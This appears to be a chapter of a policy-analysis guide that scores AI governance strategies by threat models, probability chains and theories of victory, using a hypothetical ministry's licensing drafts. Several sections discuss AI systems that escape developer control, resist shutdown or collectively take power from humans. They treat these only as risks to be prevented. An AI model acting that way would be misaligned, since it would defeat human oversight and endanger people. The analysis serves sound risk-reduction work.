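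A third use is training officials, for which realism matters less. Rich Girven of RAND says the "Day After" series aims for preparedness rather than prediction. Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching game, and its designers deliberately made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider that possibility. Real progress later turned out closer to the game than to those estimates. The faster pace was a reasonable choice for teaching, but it means that any date for AGI taken from the game reflects that choice rather than the designers' forecast.

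If the scenarios already exist, a workshop may be enough, without a game. Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe one in *AI National Security Scenarios*. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office held it in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives spent a day on five scenarios they had received in a background paper. The organisers had selected these from the 30 possible combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of human control over AI and three values for the number of leading developers, favouring extreme futures that governments tend to neglect. Two of the five feature a superintelligence that humans can control. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this is highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

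The workshop covered five futures in a day, whereas a two-hour RAND session covers one. Covering that many meant that nobody played the other side. Many of the recommendations depend on cooperation between the United States and China, and a workshop without opposing teams cannot show how either might refuse. The Canadian officials could follow it with a short game about the recommendation they care about most, with one team told to look for a way out of the agreement.

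### The limits of evidence from games

The frequency of an event in a game doesn't measure its probability. All ten of RAND's virus exercises contained a pandemic because the organisers put it there. At best, a game shows how people might respond if the crisis occurs, and the small number of sessions means that even common responses can be missed. A response that half of all groups would choose has a 6 percent chance of being absent from four sessions (0.5⁴), and one that a fifth of groups would choose has an 11 percent chance of being absent from ten (0.8¹⁰). The virus exercises had 119 participants, but people in the same room influence each other, so the results are closer to ten independent observations than to 119.

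Pooling sessions gives a larger sample but mixes different crises. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, as does the report on economic disruption. Both reports include the "Business and Civil Society" scenario and their dates overlap, so adding them up to 52 games may count some games twice.

Most players will never make the decisions they rehearse. In RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, law students, academics and researchers joined former officials in playing the president's senior security advisers. Even experienced players face no voters or retaliation in a game. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* summarises six RAND sessions about a Chinese AI system that closes off American access to Chinese networks. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use the remaining access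 before it ended. Real advisers might feel the same pressure, but a planner can't estimate from these sessions how many would give in to it.

Facilitators' assumptions are easier to check. A second team can run the same materials with a different facilitator, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for other groups to develop and run their own games. The ministry could also ask outsiders to judge the game's most important ruling. Its third draft exists because one invented party leader accepted a data centre in exchange for a delay. Before abandoning the second draft for that reason, the ministry should ask people who know parliament how likely a real leader would be to accept such an offer in an election year.

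## Threat models as a scoring criterion

The ministry now has three drafts: license at once, pay inspectors and ask for licensing powers later, or pass a licensing power that takes effect only once inspectors report a defined danger. So far, the analyst has scored these drafts in points without saying what a point measures. The points could measure how much each draft reduces the probability of a catastrophe. To judge this, the analyst sets out the steps to a catastrophe in a threat model, then asks which steps each draft would make less likely.

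### Four kinds of threat

A checklist makes threat models easier to collect. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts them into four groups by cause. Kilian and colleagues, who built their scenarios from clustered expert ratings, use much the same groups under different names.

| Hendrycks and colleagues | Kilian and colleagues | Example | Suggested measures |
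|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Misuse | Terrorists use AI to design a pathogen | Better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, liability for developers |
| AI race | Structural | Armies hand decisions to unreliable systems to keep up with a rival | Safety regulation, international coordination, public control of general-purpose AI |
| Organisational risks | Accidents | A company with poor security leaks a dangerous model | Audits, several layers of defence, strong information security |
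| Rogue AIs | Agential | A system pursues a goal nobody intended and resists shutdown | A ban on the riskiest uses, an international off-switch, research on control |

The measures come from Hendrycks and colleagues. Their risk categories overlap, because an AI race is often an early step towards another catastrophe. In one of their examples, competition leads a company to spend less on security, a model leaks, and a malicious actor obtains it. An analyst who lists that example under race, organisational risks and malicious use counts one disaster three times. It is safer to list each path once, under its last step, and treat the earlier steps as points where a measure could take effect.

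The list of threats depends on its purpose. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups threats by the kind of mitigation that works against them. The groups are misuse, where the user is the adversary; misalignment, where the AI is the adversary; mistakes, which happen because the world is complex; and structural risks, which come from incentives and culture. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment because ordinary safety practice already makes severe harm from human mistakes very unlikely, and each structural risk tends to need its own solution. That focus is reasonable for engineers, but a government that adopted it would leave out the race between states, which it can influence more than any engineer can.

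### Strategies against threats in one scenario

The next step is a table for a single scenario, here one in which progress is fast and alignment is hard. The scores are invented and run from −2 (much worse than doing nothing) to +2 (much better).

| Catastrophe | License at once | Inspect now, license later | Dormant licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to make a pathogen | +1: domestic models need safeguards, but foreign downloads don't | 0: nobody can require safeguards | +1: safeguards follow once inspectors report a danger |
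| A faulty system disables hospitals and power stations | +2: every large model must pass tests | +1: inspectors find faults but can't order repairs | +1: the same, until the power takes effect |
| A model escapes its developer's control | +1: the ministry can refuse a licence, but the developer may train abroad | 0: parliament votes too late | +1: the ministry can act on the report, but the developer may still leave |
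| Rival powers go to war over AI | −1: developers who leave speed up the race elsewhere | 0 | 0 |

The last row shows that no draft makes war less likely. If war is the most likely catastrophe in this scenario, the ministry needs a fourth strategy, probably a diplomatic one.

The columns add up to 3 for licensing at once, 1 for inspecting and 3 for the dormant licence. The tie means very little because the table doesn't include the probability of each threat. A +2 against a threat with a one in a thousand chance is worth less than a +1 against a threat with a one in twelve chance.

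### Chains of conditions

Probabilities make the rows comparable. Most catastrophes require several things to go wrong, so the analyst can write each one as a chain of conditions and estimate every link on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Here is an invented chain for the model that escapes control:

1. Within ten years, somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task (0.8).
2. Nobody has found a way to align it beforehand (0.5).
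3. Its developers fail to correct it once it is running (0.4).
4. Governments and competitors fail to stop it from taking power (0.5).

The probability of the catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08, or 8 percent.

Suppose the leading AI countries require developers to prove that they can shut a model down, and that this halves the third link. The risk falls to 4 percent. Emergency powers over data centres might then halve the fourth link, which brings it to 2 percent. Each measure would have removed 4 points on its own, but together they remove 6. Two agencies that each claimed their 4 points would between them have claimed to abolish the risk, with 2 percent still there. (The ministry's own licence would move these links far less, since most of the developers work in other countries.)

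Halving the probability of any link halves the probability of the whole chain. An analyst can therefore compare two measures against the same chain by the proportion by which each reduces the probability of its link, without knowing how high the overall risk is. This is useful because researchers disagree widely about the level of risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) cites a survey of 1,321 AI researchers in which the middle 90 percent of estimates ran from 0 to 70 percent.

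### A second path to catastrophe

The level does matter once there is more than one way to fail. Add a 5 percent chance that terrorists cause a catastrophic pandemic with the help of AI, and assume it is independent of the first chain. The world avoids catastrophe only if it avoids both, so the total risk is

1 − (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.126, or 12.6 percent.

| Measures against the escape of an AI system | Risk from the escape | Total risk |
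|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12.6% |
| Halve one link | 4% | 8.8% |
| Halve two links | 2% | 6.9% |
| Break the chain completely | 0% | 5.0% |

No amount of spending on preventing an escape brings the total risk below 5 percent. The planner's priorities also change after the first success. At the start, halving the probability of one link in the escape chain lowers the total to 8.8 percent, while halving the pandemic risk lowers it only to 10.3 percent. Once that link has been halved, halving the pandemic risk would lower the total to 6.4 percent, and halving a second link only to 6.9 percent. A planner who gave the escape chain a 1 percent chance at the outset would have started with the pandemic.

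*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that whoever builds AGI first has not necessarily won, because there are several paths to disaster. Aligning the system does not remove the other dangers, such as the people in charge of an obedient AGI using it to dominate the world. The paper adds that a danger averted once can return later, when the technology, the institutions or the people in charge have changed. A threat model that covers only ten years can miss dangers that return after that.

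Assuming that AI risks are independent is convenient but often wrong. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks, over three rounds in which the experts saw one another's reasoning. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance each of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies add no new safeguards. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If they tended to occur together, it could be as low as 21.5 percent, the highest figure for any single risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability and caution readers against inferring a high one, because the outcomes are probably correlated. Correlation also changes which measures look good, because a measure against a cause that two paths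 share, such as a race that makes every developer careless, lowers the risk from both.

### A causal model with 26 factors

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke et al., 2022) attempts to map such connections in full. A forerunner, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), used fault trees, which show the combinations of events that can produce a failure, and included interventions that might prevent the failure. The MTAIR model covers much more of the debate. By Convergence Analysis's count, 26 factors affect the probability of an existential catastrophe, directly or through one another, and each has its own smaller model. Users can enter their own probabilities in the software.

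The project's post *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes the catastrophes at the end of the model. One set of paths resembles the escape chain above. Highly capable AI arrives, nobody has aligned it in advance or can correct it afterwards, and the leading project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to neutralise any opposition. On the other paths, no single project gains such an advantage. Many AI systems may pursue goals that only roughly match what people want, until civilisation has gone irreversibly wrong. Many misaligned systems may take power from humans together. Or the AI may do exactly what its owners ask while competition between those owners destroys most of what they value. This last path involves no technical failure, so successful alignment research would not prevent it.

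The model represents a strategy as a change to one factor, and the diagram shows what else that change affects. For example, an agreement might slow AI progress after it reaches human level. The project's team expects fast progress to leave developers less time to catch and correct misbehaviour, which affects the third link in the invented chain. It also expects faster economic growth to widen the leading project's advantage, which affects the fourth. If the slowdown halved the probability of each of these links, the risk would fall from 8 percent to 2, although the planner had changed only one factor. A table with one score per threat can record this result but doesn't show how to calculate it.

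The drawback is that the arrows may be wrong. The team admits that its model is too binary and omits both recovery from a temporary loss of control and worlds where some systems are aligned and others aren't. Convergence Analysis calls the approach fragile because it needs a lot of correct work before it yields anything, and points out that safety engineers have themselves moved away from simple cause-and-effect models. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) makes a related criticism of methods that examine one path at a time and miss how risks combine and amplify each other. A research funder choosing among a dozen alignment programmes may need something like the full diagram, but the ministry, whose three drafts act on two or three links, can learn most of what it needs from a one-page chain.

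Multiplying average probabilities along a chain can understate the risk when the links depend on the same unknown. Suppose the 0.5 and 0.4 for the second and third links are averages, taken because the analyst thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Both links are 0.1 if it is easy, and they are 0.9 and 0.7 if it is hard. Each average is correct, but using them in the chain gives the same 8 percent as before, which is too low because the two failures tend to occur together when alignment is hard. Working through the chain separately gives 0.4 percent in the easy case and 25.2 percent in the hard one, for an average of 12.8 percent. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which builds on a chain of conditions by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, recommends replacing single numbers with probability distributions, but that helps only if the model lets the links vary together.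 A simpler remedy is to set the difficulty of alignment in each scenario and then work through the chain once per scenario.

### Where the numbers come from

Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), so a planner will seldom find a published probability for a particular link in a threat model. A panel can supply one through conditional forecasts, estimating the link's probability with and without a given measure. The difference between the two estimates is the measure's score.

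For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then repeated the question under various conditions.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
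| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Comparing the last two rows shows that, in a world where AI gives amateurs that ability, the two safeguards together remove 0.85 percentage points of risk a year, nearly all of the increase. Halving the figure wouldn't show what either safeguard would achieve alone, because benefits on one chain don't add. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that developers would have to keep the weights of the most advanced models private and prevent users from bypassing their safeguards, and that the major economies would all have to require screening.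 The ministry could therefore enact its share of these measures and get only a fraction of the benefit.

The study also shows why a conditional forecast can remain useful when a forecast of dates turns out to be wrong. Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. A health ministry that relied on the predicted date would have believed it had five years, while one that had written down "1.5 percent if AI passes this test" could have looked up the test result.

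It is less certain whether passing the test makes an epidemic five times as likely. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, participants forecast the results of a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate than the specialists. After seeing the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from AI, an outbreak would be twice as likely. A trial of people doing laboratory work resembles the danger more closely than a written test does, so it makes a better condition, but it is slower and more expensive to check.

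A vague condition is much less useful. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a second set of answers for a world in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address AI risks. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell from 21.5 percent to 12 for dangerous capabilities, from about 17 to 7 for competition between developers, and from 18 to 11 for concentrated power. No risk fell below 5 percent. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short to avoid anchoring the answers, and acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The experts seem to expect ordinary efforts to do more about reckless competition than about concentrated power, but the ministry can't use their answers to estimate the effect of a licence.

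Even a precisely worded question can be misread. A forecaster asked how likely a disaster is if parliament passes a licensing law may reason that parliament would act only after a frightening incident. The forecaster may then give a higher number than for a world without the law, while believing that the law helps. The question should therefore include a reason for the law passing, for example that a small party demanded it in coalition talks. Estimates also become less certain in the scenarios where they matter most. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated the risk from ransomware attacks on smaller businesses at three levels of AI capability, and their estimates spread further towards extreme outcomes as the assumed capability increased. In the ministry's fast scenarios, a median alone would leave out most of what such experts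 believe.

### Which catastrophes to count

Many of the people who score strategies this way care most about existential catastrophes, but most disasters are not existential. Convergence Analysis says that a massive cyberattack or a sudden market crash caused by AI would be terrible but would not threaten humanity's future. It considers it an open question which threats are both plausible and existential.

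Probability estimates depend heavily on the threshold for catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues set theirs at a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, and a single severe hurricane can do that much damage. They note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced probabilities of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. Some of the gap between those estimates and the ones from Saeri's panel exists because different people answered, but a planner who took one threat's probability from the panel and another's from a tournament would still be comparing disasters of very different sizes. An elected government has good reason to care about a million deaths even if they don't threaten human survival. A foundation that exists to prevent extinction needs a separate column for extinction risk, where an epidemic with 100,000 deaths is at most indirect evidence.

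Smaller harms can indirectly raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe. A flood of AI-generated falsehoods would not end civilisation, but it might leave a society less able to respond to something that could. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and argue that tolerating smaller harms lets a society "drift into danger". But a bad accident might also prompt governments to act before a worse one. Taken literally, this second argument would count against any measure that prevents accidents. It is a poor reason to let one happen, since nobody can be sure that the public will draw the right lesson or that the damage will stay small. A planner who takes the argument seriously can look for less harmful sources of warning, such as a rule that developers must report near misses. The ministry's dormant licence depends on such reports.

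### Measures that help with one threat and harm with another

Keeping model weights private makes it harder for terrorists to remove a model's safeguards. It also leaves the most powerful systems with a few companies, and concentrated power was among the five most severe risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey. The international off-switch that Hendrycks and colleagues propose against rogue AI would also concentrate power, because whoever controls it can threaten to switch off everybody else's systems.

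Racing is the hardest case to score. A government may believe that it would use AGI more responsibly than its rival, and that winning therefore makes misuse less likely. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country's own conduct affects whether the rival races at all. The score for "build it first" then depends on how fast the rival would go if it saw restraint, a forecast that advocates of racing seldom provide. An analyst can at least make sure that every measure has an entry for every threat, including threats its supporters have no interest in, because when all of a measure's entries are positive, usually nobody has looked for negative ones.

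### Lower AI risk and higher overall value

Scoring strategies only by how much they reduce threats from AI leaves out AI's benefits, including, as Convergence Analysis points out, that it might help humanity survive other dangers. A permanent worldwide ban on AI would, if it held, get the best possible score in every table in this section, though few people would conclude that it is the best policy. Suppose that delaying advanced AI by ten years lowers the existential risk from AI from 8 percent to 6, but that during those years AI would have removed 3 percentage points of risk from natural pandemics and nuclear war. The threat table would show a 2-point improvement from the delay, but the overall risk of catastrophe would rise by about 1 point.

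AI systems may also come to matter morally in their own right, in which case a future could be bad even if humans are safe. This is hard to capture in threat scores. Saeri and colleagues included harm to AI systems among their 24 risks, but their severity scale had no way to count an AI as a victim, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question.

Licensing at once drives some developers abroad, and they take jobs and tax revenue with them. The threat table leaves out these losses because they aren't catastrophes. The ministry has to enter them separately and decide how much lost revenue it would accept for each percentage point of risk removed.

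## Theories of victory as a scoring criterion

The permanent ban that would score best in every threat table may be impossible to achieve or maintain. A *theory of victory* has to address both problems, because it describes a lasting good outcome and a plausible path to it. An analyst can score the ministry's drafts by how far each would move the world along that path.

### From military strategy to AI

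The term "theory of victory" comes from the study of war. In *Theories of Victory*, a lecture at the US Naval War College, Lee (2005) compared such a theory to a road map with many possible routes to success. Strategists use it to turn a political leader's idea of victory into something that military operations can achieve. War on the Rocks' *On the Need for a Blue Theory of Victory* adds that ends and means must be causally linked. The theory has to explain why an enemy would come to prefer the other side's terms to the costs and risks of fighting on. The article calls the theories of Russia, China and North Korea "Red" and those of the United States and its allies "Blue". Roberts (2020) uses the same labels in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*.

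AI strategists kept the idea of a goal linked to a path, but they have no enemy whose surrender would end the danger. Somebody could build dangerous AI for as long as the knowledge and the computers exist, so the good outcome has to last. In a follow-up to the scenario-planning post, Katzke and Bullock of Convergence Analysis therefore divide a theory of victory into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is *existential security*, a state in which existential risk from AI is negligible indefinitely, or for long enough that people can plan the future carefully. It need not be a utopia, as long as it leaves good futures open.

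### One target instead of many dangers

Katzke and Bullock argue that it is easier to bring about one outcome than to avoid several. They compare this to chess, where beginners keep falling into traps in the opening. Instead of studying every trap, many beginners learn an opening system, an arrangement of pieces they can set up without thinking much about the opponent's moves. A single target also helps expose conflicts between measures. For example, an official who works only on terrorism may never notice the side effects of keeping model weights private. The post *What does success look like* similarly predicts that if humanity succeeds, it will probably be because somebody had a plan that some people followed, not because everyone kept reacting to urgent problems.

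A chess player, though, controls all the pieces on one side, while the ministry controls very little of what happens in AI. The argument also depends on the target being something people can build. "A world without AI catastrophes" only restates the list of threats. "The US and China can inspect each other's largest data centres and stop a training run" is more useful, because officials can work out which equipment and inspectors it requires. The analyst still needs threat models to check whether the target is safe because, as Convergence Analysis points out, easy alignment removes only the threat of AI systems with goals of their own.

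### Six good transitions

In *What success looks like* (2022), Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues wrote six short stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well, and judged how likely the stories were.

| Story | What happens | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | A simple method usually keeps AI to human values, and researchers can fix the exceptions | Unlikely |
| Many measures combine | No single safeguard is enough, but tests, monitoring and emergency plans together catch every serious failure | More plausible than easy alignment, with many ways to fail |
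| Accident and regulation | An AI trading system crashes the stock market, and governments restrict advanced AI | Somewhat unlikely, but likelier than the two above |
| Alignment by chance | The first transformative system happens to be aligned, and its operators use it to align later ones | Unlikely |
| US–China cooperation | The great powers restrict advanced AI until joint research makes it safe | Works only if all the relevant powers cooperate and can restrain the rest |
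| Apollo Project for AI | One government gets far enough ahead to afford safety work and persuades the others to stop | A sufficient lead is somewhat unlikely |

The first and fourth stories depend on luck, so they are closer to scenarios than to plans. A ministry can't control whether alignment is easy, and it shouldn't cause an accident, but it can prepare for one. A commenter on the post doubted that an accident would help much, because other governments might blame the country responsible and fix only the fault that caused it. New rules might also cover only the use of AI, not its development. The ministry could partly avoid this by drafting its dormant licence to cover training now, so that it is ready if an accident creates the political will to activate it.

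Hobbhahn and colleagues also list measures that would help in each story. Red teams, which attack a system to find its faults, appear in three of the six lists, more than any other measure. International treaties appear in two, the lists for alignment by chance and for US–China cooperation. These counts are a rough guide at best, because an unlikely story counts as much as a likely one.

The set also deliberately omits the "pivotal act", in which the first group with aligned AI uses it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous system. When asked about it, the team replied that they had left it out because it might damage the reputation of effective altruism, the philanthropic movement they were writing for. A planner who copies a published list should therefore check whether any theories were left out to protect someone's reputation.

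### What a survey of specialists asked

Rethink Priorities, a think tank, approached 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about long-term AI governance for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and received 107 replies. It asked respondents for their theory of victory, which it defined as the main high-level plan by which humanity could plausibly manage transformative AI and get long-lasting good outcomes. It also asked how they would feel about money going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce the risk of AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project. An example from global health is "develop cheaper malaria vaccines".

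Rethink Priorities gives the results only to people who request access, and expects them to follow a policy on sharing. The categories of theory are public, however. Convergence Analysis lists five, which it credits to Räuker and Aird:

1. An international body monitors AI development and prevents unsafe systems.
2. The United States, probably with allies, uses its influence to do the same, for instance through its hold on the supply of chips.
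3. The leading companies give safety more priority, coordinate with each other and push for wider action.
4. One company builds a minimal aligned AGI and uses it to end the period of greatest danger.
5. Humanity "muddles through" with many different measures and institutions that can adapt.

Convergence Analysis notes that these largely overlap with the six stories. Since Räuker worked on both lists, the overlap isn't independent confirmation. The survey dates from October and November 2022, just before ChatGPT brought AI to most politicians' attention, so even planners with access to the results should be wary of treating them as current opinion.

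### Moratorium, Leviathan or defence

Katzke and Bullock discuss three theories. Under a *moratorium*, countries agree to indefinitely stop AI development beyond a certain threshold. An *AI Leviathan* is a single well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with one, that can stop anyone else from building dangerous AI. It could belong to whoever develops transformative AI first, or several countries could create it together. *Defensive acceleration*, a term from Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin, means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity, so that defence stays ahead of attack.

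Moratorium and Leviathan both have precedents from the 1940s. Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate before a nuclear arms race began, but Churchill opposed him. Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its monopoly on the bomb to impose disarmament on almost everyone else, by war if necessary. Albert Einstein objected that defeating the Soviet Union would require a ground invasion and leave western Europe in ruins. The monopoly ended in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

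The comparison with AI is imperfect. A country that built a bomb didn't have to worry that the bomb would pursue its own goals, so the leader in an AI race may have more reason to stop. But AI is harder to give up, because it could bring medicines and economic growth, while a bomb has few peaceful uses. A trained model is also much easier for thieves to copy than an arsenal.

### Maps with more theories

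*Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance* distinguishes 15 perspectives, each with its own assumptions about the strategic parameters and its own theory of victory. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues compare nine theories in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*. BlueDot Impact's course page *Visions of Victory* describes the nine as a map with two axes: whether companies or governments control AI, and whether development is centralised or spread among many actors.

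Delaney and colleagues rate each vision on feasibility and on the risks of takeover by misaligned AI, war, and a small group using AI to seize power. They then identify the disagreements that lead people to prefer different visions, such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between states. If the ministry's advisers prefer different visions only because they disagree about the speed of progress, each can recommend one vision for the slow scenarios and another for the fast ones.

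### Three tests and the questions behind them

Convergence Analysis suggests that a theory of victory should be plausible, action-guiding and sustainable. An analyst can turn each condition into a question and score the answer from 0 to 2.

- **Plausible:** who would take each step, and why would they want to? A theory in which every AI company immediately and voluntarily stops gets 0.
- **Action-guiding:** what would the ministry do differently this year if it adopted the theory? Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier gets 0.
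- **Sustainable:** once the world reaches the endgame, how likely is it to fail over the next hundred years?

The scores below are illustrative. Most of the reasons come from Katzke and Bullock.

| Theory | Plausible | Action-guiding | Sustainable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | 1: requires unprecedented cooperation | 2: control computing power and build institutions to enforce the limits | 1: safe while it holds, but better algorithms may make it harder to enforce |
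| AI Leviathan | 1: only if its makers can control it | 1: build it, but who should, and when should it receive its powers? | 2: could enforce a ban indefinitely |
| Defensive acceleration | 1: companies seeking profit won't reliably favour defence | 1: fund defence, but nobody always knows which technologies defend | 1: safe while defence stays ahead |

Adding up each row would be a mistake, because an implausible theory doesn't become useful by being permanent. A 0 on any test should rule the theory out. The Leviathan's 2 for sustainability also reflects a danger, since the same power that makes it last could make its makers' mistakes impossible to undo. Katzke and Bullock therefore require an endgame to preserve options, and the analyst should add a fourth test of whether people could change their minds in fifty years. A moratorium passes because governments can lift it, but a Leviathan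 passes only if humans keep control of it, and a malicious or foolish leader could then capture it.

Katzke and Bullock also propose a rule for choosing between a Leviathan and a moratorium. They say a Leviathan isn't worth it if the first transformative AI is more likely to have problematic goals than a moratorium is to succeed without one. This compares the wrong probabilities. Suppose the system has a 30 percent chance of having problematic goals and a moratorium has a 20 percent chance of succeeding. Under their rule, a planner would reject the Leviathan, although it would work 70 percent of the time if bad goals were the only danger. The planner should compare the system's chance of bad goals with the moratorium's chance of failing, here 80 percent. The planner should then adjust for the danger of lock-in and for what each failure would leave behind, since a failed moratorium might leave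 time to try something else.

### The arithmetic of lasting safety

Let *h*₁ be the probability of an existential catastrophe in the first year, *h*₂ the probability in the second year if the first was safe, and so on. The total risk over *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_T).

A risk of 1 percent a year adds up to 63 percent over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), though a government with a four-year term may find it tolerable. If the annual risk instead starts at 1 percent and falls steadily, halving every ten years, the total never exceeds about 14 percent.

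| Annual risk | Total after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 9.6% | 39% | 63% |
| 1% at first, halving every ten years | 7.2% | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| 0.1% at first, doubling every ten years | 1.4% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| One in a million, constant | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.01% |

The third row could describe a moratorium that relies on monitoring large data centres while better algorithms let dangerous AI run on ever smaller computers. It would look like a great success in its first decade, so an analyst who scored only that decade would rank it above the second row, where risk declines over time and which is far safer over a century.

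Convergence Analysis concludes that a theory of victory should ideally keep reducing the annual risk, not just hold it at a low level. But a tiny constant risk may be good enough. At one in a million a year, the total risk wouldn't reach 14 percent for about 150,000 years. Scoring the total risk over a stated period therefore makes more sense than scoring the direction of the trend. Convergence Analysis's own numerical standard is looser than it sounds. Katzke and Bullock ask for an expected time to failure of several hundred or thousand years, but a constant risk with an expected time of 1,000 years still gives a 9.5 percent chance of catastrophe per century.

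Nobody can confirm a tiny constant rate from experience. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without a nuclear war. Even if the risk had been 1 percent every year, the chance of getting through those 77 years would have been 46 percent. An analyst who claims a rate of one in a million must therefore argue from how the system works, for example how many independent safeguards would have to fail at once.

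A theory that fails the sustainability test can still be useful for delaying AI. Suppose transformative AI would bring a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if it arrived now, but only 15 percent after ten more years of safety research. If a fragile agreement delayed it for those ten years, with a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰ × 0.85, or about 23 percent. That is lower than 30 percent, even though the agreement would be a terrible permanent arrangement. If research lowered the later risk only to 25 percent, the total would be about 32 percent, and the delay would make catastrophe more likely.

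### Conditions in four possible worlds

The plausibility test is hard to apply in general, because a theory that is plausible in one scenario may be hopeless in another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to cause human extinction by default. The table gives their ratings of the risks.

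| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI, then stop it together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | Washington races to superintelligence and seeks control of AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies lead and governments mostly leave them alone | High | High | Medium | Medium |
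| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold AI back by threatening each other's projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and their ratings support it. But the ratings appear to describe the risks once a halt is in place, since they list "difficult to implement" separately, as a drawback. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe from 30 percent to 2 percent but has only a one in five chance of happening. A country that pursues a halt then faces a risk of 24.4 percent. A halt could still be the best option, but by a much smaller margin than the table suggests.

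A national project is a strategy for Washington, but a ministry in a small country faces all four as scenarios and can ask which theories of victory would still be achievable in each. To answer this, an analyst lists what each theory requires, then checks those requirements against each scenario. A moratorium requires rival powers that agree to stop, inspectors who can find the chips, and dangerous models that haven't already spread. A Leviathan requires a project with a clear lead, an AI system its makers can control, and rivals that don't attack first. Defensive acceleration requires defences that work in every important field, and AI that is safe enough to help develop them.

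| | Moratorium | AI Leviathan | Defensive acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Achievable if inspections work | Blocked while the halt lasts | More time to build defences with narrow AI |
| US National Project | Possible if the project's leaders decide that continuing is too dangerous | Its best chance, if the lead is real and the system is aligned | Fewer potential attackers have AI, but the project seeks superiority over its rivals |
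| Light-Touch | Needs a change of mind before dangerous models spread | A company could get ahead, but foreign spies would probably steal its models | Its natural setting, but biological weapons may be easier to make than to stop |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mutual monitoring could grow into a treaty | Rivals would sabotage the leader | Strong defences could upset the deterrence that keeps AI in check |

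Each cell can hide several conditions. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for a US national project to fail: too small a lead, the spread of dangerous capabilities, war, technical limits on progress, misalignment, no decisive advantage over other countries, and bad government, such as a power grab. If the project had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, given that it had avoided the earlier ones, its chance of avoiding all seven would be only 48 percent.

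The threat of sabotage works only if states can detect a forbidden project and stop it before it gives its owner a decisive lead. If a rival needs six months to gain that lead, but spies take four months to notice the project and leaders take three more to act, sabotage would come a month too late. Countries could gain time by dismantling some of their data centres or letting each other inspect them. Barnett and Scher observe that the arrangement would then look much like an off switch, although it began without any cooperation.

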